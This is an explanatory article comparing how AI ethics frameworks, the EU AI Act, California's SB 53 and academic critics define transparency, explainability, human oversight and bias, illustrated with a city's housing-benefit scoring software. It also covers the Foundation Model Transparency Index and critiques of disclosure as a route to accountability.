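# How AI ethics frameworks and their critics define transparency, explainability, human oversight, bias and responsible innovation

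## What AI ethics frameworks are and who criticises them

An AI ethics framework is a public set of principles or requirements for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, international bodies, standards organisations and companies write them, and some legislators have turned the principles into law. Most date from 2017 or later. They differ considerably in length and in how binding they are, but they commonly say that AI systems should be transparent and explainable, that people should oversee these systems, that their makers should address bias, and that innovation in general should be responsible.

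The meanings of terms such as transparency are less settled than their wide use suggests. For example, a city might buy software to score applications for housing benefit. European law calls the company that built the software the provider, the city that uses it the deployer, and the applicant an affected person. A demand for transparency might require the company to give the city a proper manual, the city to tell applicants that software scored them, or either of them to open the code to an auditor. These duties have different costs, and the city and its supplier could meet one while ignoring the others. Scholars who criticise the frameworks often examine such ambiguities, asking what a definition assumes, who wrote it, whom it serves and what it obscures.

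### The main frameworks and their legal force

Most of the definitions in dispute come from six sources, and only one of the six is binding law.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements, including transparency and human oversight, but are not legally binding. Their influence has been indirect, through the later EU statute that drew on them.

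The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019 and revised it in November 2023 and May 2024. Governments that adhere to it make a political rather than a legal commitment. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. UNESCO has a far wider membership, but its Recommendation has much the same force. It asks states to report on what they have done, and UNESCO cannot penalise those that have not acted.

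The best-known American text is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. On its web page for the framework, NIST offers it for voluntary use. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction could well affect the framework's account of bias, which relies on the idea of equity. As of August 2026 NIST described a revision as in progress, and the 2023 text was still current.

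The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint technical standards. These include ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Companies adopt these standards by choice, although a customer can write one into a contract and a legislator can refer to one in a law.

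The exception is the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It binds providers and deployers in every member state, and authorities can fine those who break it. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems such as software for hiring or policing, requires disclosure in some other cases, and leaves most remaining systems alone.

### How far the frameworks agree

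The usual baseline is a count of AI ethics guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, wanted to know whether a global agreement on ethical AI was forming. They found 84 documents through four web pages that collected links to guidelines, keyword searches on Google, and monitoring for new documents until 23 April 2019. Two reviewers read the texts independently and derived eleven principles from their wording. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half.

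| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | bias, discrimination, equality, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal information |

The other six were beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

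The count of 73 for transparency includes documents that asked only for disclosure and documents that asked only for explainability. It therefore measures how many documents mention at least one of a group of related ideas, not how many agree on any one of them. Jobin and colleagues similarly found that the documents diverged on what each principle means, why it matters, which issues and actors it covers, and how to put it into practice.

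The documents differed widely on what transparency requires. Some recommended that developers disclose source code, while others recommended disclosing how data is used, the system's limits, who is responsible for it, or even how much money was invested in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions were proposed mostly by the private sector. Private issuers mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or unwanted bias. The phrase "responsible AI" was common, but very few documents defined responsibility.

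Human oversight appears among the eleven only as a means to other ends. This may reflect the sorting as much as the content of the documents. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) summarises a smaller review of 36 documents, in which Fjeld and colleagues made "human control of technology" a separate category and found it in 69% of the sample.

Corrêa and colleagues did a larger review. They merged two public inventories of AI guidelines, with 167 and 90 entries, removed duplicates and searched the web for more guidelines. They ended up with 200 documents from 37 countries, in five languages, and sorted the contents into 17 principles. Nearly two thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019. The team released its data, which it said earlier reviewers had not done.

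Corrêa and colleagues also examined the legal force of the 200 documents they reviewed. About 98% offered guidance without legal obligation, and 4.5% proposed binding rules (a document could do both). Only 18.7% of government documents proposed binding rules, although governments are the only issuers that can make binding law. Just 111 of the 200 documents tried to define the technology they were about.

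Both samples lean heavily towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom issued more than a third of the documents in the 2019 count, and African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. The 2023 sample had one African document and seven from Latin America. Corrêa and colleagues attribute part of this imbalance to their own method. They point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had data protection and privacy laws, which a search for "AI guidelines" misses.

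The 2019 count is now dated. Of the six sources above, only the EU expert group's guidelines came out early enough to be counted. A more basic limit is that both reviews merge categories. Jobin and colleagues combined transparency with explainability, and the 2023 team grouped both with auditability. Neither review can therefore show how many frameworks call for an explanation rather than a disclosure, which can only be learned by reading the frameworks' definitions.

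### Where the AI Act stands

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its first bans have applied since February 2025 and most of its other rules since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on the same date. They include the requirements on data and bias, information for deployers and human oversight, which are most of the provisions that would give the contested terms a legal meaning.

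Legislators postponed these duties in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, policing and access to public benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency could therefore run an old scoring system unchanged for more than three years before the high-risk rules apply to it.

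Sources differ on when the legislators adopted the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable briefing updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, the authoritative record, dates the regulation 8 July 2026, with publication on 24 July and entry into force on 27 July. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June.

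The delay has to do with the technical standards that the Act relies on to fill in its general requirements. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each one against the Act. If satisfied, the Commission has a reference to the standard published in the Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the matching part of the law.

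In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and the Commission set another, which the European Parliament gives as August 2025 and a presentation from the Council of the EU gives as August 2026. Most of the standards had not appeared by either date. The first to appear was EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced at the end of July. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, records it as in force from 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its governance, documentation and control of a system over its life. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the standard on risk management was still a draft for comment in May, and in October the Parliament's researchers listed every standard except EN 18286 as under development.

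So committees of engineers and officials are still working out much of what the binding words will mean in practice. In late November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, who as European Ombudswoman investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the European Commission to make this process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

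### Who the critics are

Some critics object to what the guidelines leave out. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff compared a smaller set of prominent documents and found little on labour rights, military uses or disinformation, and few technical means of carrying out the principles. He also doubted that the guidelines influence conduct much. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* quotes him as writing that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims". The AI Act partly addresses that complaint, but only in Europe, for some systems, and once its duties apply.

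Other critics object to the definitions themselves, and they come from several disciplines that do not always agree. Science and technology studies examines how laboratories, firms and public offices produce knowledge and machines. Its scholars tend to look beyond the software and ask whether a decision happens in the model or in the office, contract and form around it. Scholars in critical legal studies see law more as a product of power and conflict than as a neutral set of rules. They often ask who has the time, money and standing to use a right that the law grants.

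Feminist scholars hold that what people know depends partly on their position in society, and decolonial scholars trace how colonial rule still shapes whose knowledge carries authority. Both groups would ask who chose a dataset's categories and whether the people sorted into them had any say. The thin coverage of Africa and Latin America in the two reviews is some reason to ask who has a say even before looking at a dataset.

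Analytic philosophers break a concept into parts and test it against cases. They ask, for example, what a person must be able to know or do to count as overseeing a machine. They often want a better definition, whereas scholars of science and technology may doubt that any definition will solve the problem.

AI ethics frameworks and their critics overlap. The 84 documents reviewed in 2019 include reports by the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York known for its criticism of the industry.

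### Five questions for a definition

Definitions from such different places are hard to compare directly. It helps to put the same questions to each of them:

- What should someone be able to know or control?
- Who is that someone?
- What is the knowledge or control for?
- Who owes it to them?
- What would count as failure?

The last two are the easiest to overlook. A principle can describe a goal in detail without making anyone responsible for achieving it, and if no outcome would count as failure, nobody can check compliance.

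Testing an AI system for bias may require sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, which EU law generally forbids organisations to process. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a, added by the EU's 2026 regulation, extends the exception to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI, under strict safeguards. It also states that the paragraph "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction."

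The article's exception lets providers and deployers use sensitive data to detect bias likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The preamble calls bias detection a substantial public interest and gives the example of risk-scoring tools that can shut certain groups out of public services. The article bars other parties from access to the sensitive data, so an outside researcher could not use this exception to repeat the test on the same records. It requires a written reason for using the data, but does not require anyone to publish what the test found or to tell the people whose data was used.

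Nobody has a duty to test for bias under this paragraph, though careless handling of the data would breach it. There is a reasonable case for drafting it this way, because a general duty to test could push thousands of organisations into collecting sensitive data they would otherwise not collect. Providers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to examine their data for bias once the postponed rules apply, and discrimination law already covers deployers. Still, a city that uses a scoring tool outside the high-risk category to license market traders would have no duty under the article to check whether the tool is biased against anyone.

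## Transparency as information that developers must provide

Most frameworks treat transparency as a duty of whoever builds or runs an AI system to give other people information about it. They differ on what information is required, who receives it and how much the developer may withhold.

### The definitions compared

The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines apply transparency to the data, the system and the business model, and divide it into three parts. Traceability means documenting the algorithms, the datasets, and how the data was gathered and labelled, so that someone can later find out why a decision went wrong. Explainability, which other texts often treat separately, means explaining both the technical process and the human decisions around it. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with AI, and telling users how accurate the system is and where it fails.

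Explainability includes the business model, so an organisation should be able to say why it deployed a system and how far the system shapes its decisions. This demand is unusual, and the laws described below mostly leave it out. For example, a manual for software that scores housing benefit claims could describe the software's accuracy in detail without revealing whether the city bought it to speed up payments or to cut spending.

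Principle 1.3 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four kinds of information. In the current wording, everyone with an active part in building or running AI should provide information that

- gives people a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limits;
- makes people aware when they are interacting with one, including at work;
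- sets out in plain language the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful", so that those affected can understand it;
- enables people whom an output harms to challenge it.

The qualifier in the third item was added in the 2024 revision. In the 2019 version, the fourth item included the plain-language account of factors and logic, without the qualifier, as the basis for challenging an outcome. The OECD describes the change as a clarification, and the list is now more specific and mentions sources of data. But a developer can now say that a plain account is not feasible, and the person challenging the result can claim only information of an unspecified kind.

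The commentary in the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* adds that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, because these may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome and because they may be trade secrets. The first reason is persuasive in the case of a benefit applicant, but much less so in the case of an auditor, who may be able to read the code.

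UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation describes transparency as aiming to give the people concerned appropriate information so that they can understand and trust a system. Under the Recommendation, people should know when AI makes or informs a decision, and should be able to request an explanation from the company or public body responsible. Where a system seriously threatens human rights, transparency may also require sharing code or datasets, which the OECD generally rules out as a requirement.

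The ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary defines transparency separately for organisations and systems. A transparent organisation communicates its relevant activities and decisions to stakeholders in a way they can understand. A system is transparent if stakeholders can get appropriate information about it. A supplier's system could meet the second definition while the supplier fails the first, for example if the supplier publishes thorough technical documents without explaining why it withdrew an earlier product.

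A newer standard, ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), provides a taxonomy of transparency that sorts information into named items at four levels: the context of use, the system, the model and the dataset. This gives suppliers a common vocabulary, which should make their documents easier to compare. Contracts and legislation determine which items a supplier must provide, and to whom.

All four bodies use the word "appropriate" to limit what people should receive. Without a more specific rule, the organisation that holds the information will usually decide what is appropriate, which is one of the critics' main complaints.

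### What the AI Act requires, and for whom

The AI Act replaces some of that discretion with lists, and the lists vary with the recipient. Article 13 is about deployers. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly, and must supply instructions for use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these instructions must cover at least:

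- the system's intended purpose and its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- known circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the hardware and maintenance the system needs, and changes the provider has already planned.

Some of the most useful items are conditional. The provider must report how the system performs on particular groups of people, and give information about training and testing data, only "when appropriate". It must also describe technical features that help to explain an output "where applicable", but this item does not require it to build such features.

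All this information goes to the deployer. Under Article 13, a city would receive the manual for its scoring software, but applicants, journalists and outside researchers would have no right to see it. Article 13 is also one of the postponed high-risk rules.

Article 50 is about the people who meet AI or its products, and it has applied since August 2026. It contains four duties:

| Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
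|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | The fact is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | Help with standard editing; changes that are not substantial |
| Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data | Inform the people exposed to the system | None beyond law enforcement |
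| Deployers who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI made or altered the content | Text that has had human review and for which someone holds editorial responsibility; a lighter duty for art and satire |

Each duty also has an exception for law enforcement. Providers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

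The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they explain what the obligations require in practice. A company cannot meet the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI through its terms and conditions, by calling a chatbot an "assistant", or with a general notice that services on its website use AI. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. The Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to those where almost no doubt remains. It covers a code-review tool for professional programmers but not a chatbot on a public helpdesk.

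People learn from these notices that AI is present, but little about how it works. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers to common questions, says that deployers of emotion recognition do not have to tell people what the system is for. A correct notice also does not show that the use is lawful. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in most workplaces, even if people are notified.

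The first duty also covers only direct interaction, so it does not apply to software that scores a housing benefit claim without communicating with the applicant. Article 26(11) addresses this gap by requiring deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This provision is also among the postponed rules.

Article 53 covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which other companies build into their own products. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must provide information to three audiences. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, this includes the computing power used for training and the model's energy consumption. Companies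 that want to build on the model get an account of its capabilities and limits. This must include, among other things listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policies and the release date. The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

Providers may protect trade secrets in what they give to other companies, and authorities must keep what they receive confidential. Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the first two sets of documents unless the model poses systemic risks, but they must still publish the summary.

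That summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights. The AI Office's (2025) presentation on the summary template cites the Act's preamble, which calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* explains that the finished template requires more detail about publicly available datasets than about licensed data, a difference the European Commission justifies as protection for trade secrets. The public therefore learns least about the data it could not have found for itself. This matters less for copyright holders, since those who licensed their work already know from their contracts, but researchers who want to know what shaped a model have no comparable source.

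### California's law on frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law has a narrower subject than the European rules. It mostly concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the ways it lists is by helping someone make a biological weapon. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archived copy of the full text.

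Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce these risks, and must follow it. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Smaller developers need to include only basic product information: the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The required contents do not include information about training data or bias.

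Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but from 2027 the public will get an anonymised annual summary of incidents. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

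California's SB 53 is unusually clear about what developers may withhold. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier transparency, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

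### Measuring disclosure

Developers make these disclosures in documents, so outsiders can count them. The best-known attempt to do so covers developers of foundation models, a near-synonym for general-purpose models. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator that a company's disclosures satisfied. Of these indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release terms; and 36 cover what happens after release, from usage statistics to the reporting of misuse.

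Seven companies submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The index team compiled reports for the other six from public information, using AI agents to help with the search and checking what the agents found.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and was in the top group with Writer and AI21 Labs. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral was near the bottom, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they had done to reduce those risks.

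Companies generally disclosed the least about training data, computing power, usage and the effects of their models on the economy. They published many test results, but no company adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much of a good result comes from memorization.

Companies that released a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were not necessarily open about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released weights and averaged 30 points in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The type of customer seems to matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on data, labour and computing as the other nine. This may be because business customers ask for more paperwork, although four companies are a small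 group and IBM raises their average considerably.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but the three figures are not strictly comparable. In 2024 companies could submit reports containing information they had not published before, which explains much of that year's gain. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and added companies, including the low-scoring xAI. Some of the decline does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 edition is now a year old, and the models it covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are no longer the companies' latest.

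A high score shows that a company has answered many questions, even if the answers are unfavorable. A developer earns the same point for disclosing its carbon emissions whether they are large or small, and a published risk evaluation counts even if it found serious risks. Some indicators reward things that would help outsiders check the answers, such as releasing the code behind an evaluation, but most reward the statement itself. Effort also affects scores a lot. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. IBM's score of 95 reflects how much it disclosed about building its Granite model, but does not cover how a bank that licenses Granite treats loan applicants.

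A more recent review, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, covers only how 13 providers document the impact of their models after release. It examined more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). It has the same difficulty, since harm that nobody has documented would not appear in it.

### The case for disclosure and its limits

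The strongest practical argument for defining transparency as information that developers must provide is that an authority can enforce it. An inspector can check whether a manual states an accuracy figure, or whether a chatbot identified itself, without first deciding what it means to understand a neural network. Disclosure also scales well, because one set of instructions serves every city that buys the same software. If suppliers report the same items, a buyer can compare them before signing a contract. Most citizens will never read these documents, but they may benefit when journalists, researchers and competitors do.

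Another argument for mandatory disclosure is that policymakers do not yet know what rules to write. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act early and may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. Mandatory disclosure is a way to gather evidence in the meantime. This seems a reasonable defence of SB 53, provided that legislators eventually use the evidence.

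Supporters of disclosure accept that it has limits. The most common limit is trade secrets, and every law described here allows for them. The exemption protects real investments, but an outsider can rarely judge whether a particular secret deserves it. Security is harder to dismiss, because some information helps attackers as well as regulators. The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards companies a point for disclosing how they protect their model weights from theft. A general description of those protections probably does little harm, but in this area more disclosure is not obviously better.

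Readers also have limited attention. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people ignore notices that appear everywhere. It considers a single prominent notice enough in most cases and recommends reminders where the stakes are higher, as with health advice, AI companions or systems that children use. The OECD also accepts that some disclosures may become less effective or less desirable as AI spreads. If nearly every helpdesk, search page and news site carries an AI label, people will learn very little from the label about any one of them.

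Documents also have to be true to be useful, and *Trust but Verify* treats disclosure as insufficient on its own. It argues that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to outside evaluation and report how far evaluators were involved, but it does not require them to involve any.

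## Transparency as the power to inspect and hold to account

Critical scholars treat transparency as outsiders' ability to inspect a system, understand it and use what they find to hold someone to account. They often start from the position of a person affected by the system. For example, a city might receive everything the law entitles it to know about its housing benefit software, including a manual with accuracy figures. An applicant whom the software ranked low might still be unable to find out what it did with her claim, and nobody might have to answer to her for the result. These scholars disagree about how much inspection achieves on its own.

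### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons an outsider may be unable to tell how a system reached a result. Each needs a different remedy.

The simplest barrier to inspection is deliberate secrecy, as when a company hides its code from competitors or an agency hides its fraud indicators from fraudsters. A law can force them to disclose, or an auditor can inspect the code and keep it confidential.

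Lack of technical skill is a separate obstacle. Few people can read code, so most benefit applicants would learn nothing from seeing it published. Wider education would help in the long run. In the meantime, an applicant needs someone who can read the code for her, such as a journalist or a campaign group with a programmer on its staff.

The last source of opacity is a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. Burrell's example is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network does not break the task into parts like these. Training adjusts its numerical weights until the answers are mostly right, and even the full set of weights does not provide a reason that a person would recognise. Disclosure and education do little here, because the engineers already have the code and the skill to read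 it. The remaining options are to use a simpler model, to test the results for patterns such as discrimination, or to keep machine learning out of certain decisions.

An applicant can easily face all of these obstacles. If a court ordered the supplier to publish its code, she would need an expert to read it, and the expert might find little more than a long list of weights.

### Why seeing a system is not governing it

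While Burrell asks what prevents people from seeing into a system, *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) examines what they would gain from being able to see into it. Many calls for openness assume that observing a system produces insight, and that this insight gives people the knowledge to govern it. The article lists ten limits to this ideal, of which five matter most for AI.

Exposure has little effect on an organisation that has nothing to fear from it. The article gives the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information and have so far withstood demands for openness. Once brokers have traded a piece of data, its origin is often impossible to trace, so even a well-documented complaint may have no obvious target.

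An organisation can also hide information by disclosing too much. If it has to share its records, it can print all of them, on hundreds of reams of paper, and leave the other side to search for the incriminating page. An AI supplier could do much the same with system logs.

Even well-organised disclosures leave individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, much as shoppers do when comparing products. Unlike a shopper, however, a housing benefit applicant cannot take her claim to another city because its software is better.

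Some faults are hard to locate even with full access to a system. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could see the whole design but could not say precisely where the problem arose.

Released code and training data also go out of date when the supplier updates the system. An applicant who appeals after a year would need the version that scored her claim, which the supplier may not have kept.

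Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should look across a system rather than inside it. They use "system" to mean the code together with the people, institutions and habits around it. In the city's case, the system would include the caseworkers' targets, the wording of the form and the time an official has to question a score, none of which would appear in a complete copy of the model.

The article makes a conceptual argument with illustrations and does not measure how often each limit occurs. It concludes that access to code may be necessary for accountability but is not enough, which is a more moderate position than the list suggests.

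Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, object that this criticism blames transparency for not doing something it was never meant to do. In their view, transparency only makes things visible. Parliaments, courts and regulators then have to question what they see and impose consequences, and if they do nothing, accountability has failed. This is a good answer in the case of the data brokers, where no authority is willing to act. It is less convincing for the photo app, because a regulator with access to every file could have been as puzzled as the engineers.

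### How communication replaced disclosure

Busuioc and colleagues think that policymakers have changed the meaning of transparency in a way that favours those under scrutiny.

Transparency originally meant making an institution visible to outsiders through its documents, such as minutes, transcripts and datasets. The institution had to grant access but did not rewrite the documents, so officials had fewer chances to polish them. The article calls this the logic of disclosure.

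Under the "logic of communication", an institution keeps the original material hidden and describes it instead. The main example from outside AI is the European Central Bank. When pressed to be more open, the bank resisted releasing raw information. It argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, which left the bank to decide what the public would understand.

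The authors find the same shift in AI policy. Looking inside a neural network does not reliably lead to understanding, so many scholars and officials concluded that people need explanations more than access. The EU expert group, for instance, made explainability part of its definition of transparency. But the explanation usually comes from the provider, which has a commercial interest in how its product looks, and outsiders have no independent way to check it. (Explanations can mislead even when the provider is honest.)

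Counting an explanation as transparency can increase secrecy, because requests to open the system then seem unnecessary and the provider can more easily protect its trade secrets.

The argument is persuasive when people get an explanation instead of access to the information, but much less so when they get both. Busuioc and colleagues say they do not object to accessible information as such. Their distinction between raw and processed information is also a little too sharp. An official decided which boxes to put on the benefit form, so the raw dataset already reflects a view of what matters about a claimant.

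### From the draft AI Act to the final one

Busuioc and colleagues tested this argument on the draft AI Act, which was still under negotiation in 2022. They concluded that a provider could satisfy most of the transparency rules without revealing how its system worked. The instructions for use could consist of guidance and statistics about the system's outputs. The draft required systems to be "sufficiently transparent", but most providers would assess their own compliance and so decide what was sufficient.

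Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules, had stronger powers and could obtain training data and source code. But they had to keep what they learned confidential, and they depended on providers to report problems. The draft gave affected people no way to complain. The article calls such complaints "fire alarms" because they help a busy regulator decide where to look.

Legislators answered several of these objections in the final Act, though not the one about confidentiality.

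| Issue | Draft Act | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | No route for affected people | Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority |
| Duties of deployers to affected people | Very few | Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide about them, and in some cases must explain its role |
| Public database | Providers register high-risk systems | Public authorities must also register their use of them, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section |
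| Impact on rights | No assessment by deployers | Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems |
| Source code | Authorities can obtain it if they need it to check compliance | Authorities must also show that tests and the provider's documents were not enough |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and security | Largely the same |

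The Act also sets up two fire alarms, in the article's sense, by extending EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches and by letting a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission's AI Office to serious risks from general-purpose models.

These changes are substantial, but most of what the public receives is still communication. The public database contains the deployer's summary of each rights assessment. Access to source code is, if anything, narrower than in the draft. Most of the new duties concern high-risk systems, so they will have little effect until the postponed rules apply.

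In *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, Söderlund (2025) studied the final Act together with EU laws on data protection and online platforms. Söderlund finds that individuals have some rights to information, but that these rights are too few to make AI trustworthy on their own. Oversight bodies have a high level of access, so Söderlund places most hope in them, but warns that much depends on their resources, their commitment to enforcement and their independence from political and industry pressure.

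### Transparency as a "floating signifier"

Some scholars doubt that "transparency" has a fixed meaning. They call it a floating signifier, a term that people can use in different senses while appearing to agree. Busuioc and colleagues take the phrase from the cultural theorist Clare Birchall. Söderlund uses it for one of four levels at which people discuss AI transparency. The others are transparency as an objective in itself, as an ideal of government and as a practical tool of government.

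The idea helps explain why so many guidelines endorse transparency but call for such different things. It also explains some of the word's political appeal, since a minister, a software company and a protest group can all promise transparency.

But the claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of *Reclaiming transparency*. If the word has no content of its own, policymakers cannot have betrayed its original meaning, and there is nothing to reclaim. The article answers that transparency lacks specific content but has a form, that of a medium people see through. It quotes the legal scholar Ida Koivisto, who describes the original meaning as "the promise of unmediated visibility". That meaning rules out a press release as transparency, but it does not settle whether an applicant should see the source code, the training data or the caseworker's notes. To decide that, people have to argue about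 what she needs the information for.

### Who can use raw information

Critics of disclosure make the practical objection that most people could do nothing with what is disclosed. Busuioc and colleagues cite two scholars who compare finding the relevant facts in a fully disclosed system to looking for a needle in a haystack. Ananny and Crawford make a similar point with their example of reams of paper.

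Defenders reply that experts can read the material on the public's behalf. Most citizens don't read a company's accounts, but they benefit when an analyst does. Journalists with programming skills and academic researchers have already done this for AI. They usually have no access to a system's inner workings, so they feed it inputs and guess at its rules from the results, which is slow and can be inconclusive. For example, US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants, and scientists have since rebuilt parts of it. But according to Busuioc and colleagues, outsiders still cannot tell whether it is biased, because its owner has never disclosed the model.

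The reply works only if the experts exist and have time. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. COMPAS has attracted one because American criminal justice is a prominent subject. A mid-sized city's benefit software may never interest a journalist, in which case publishing its code would change very little.

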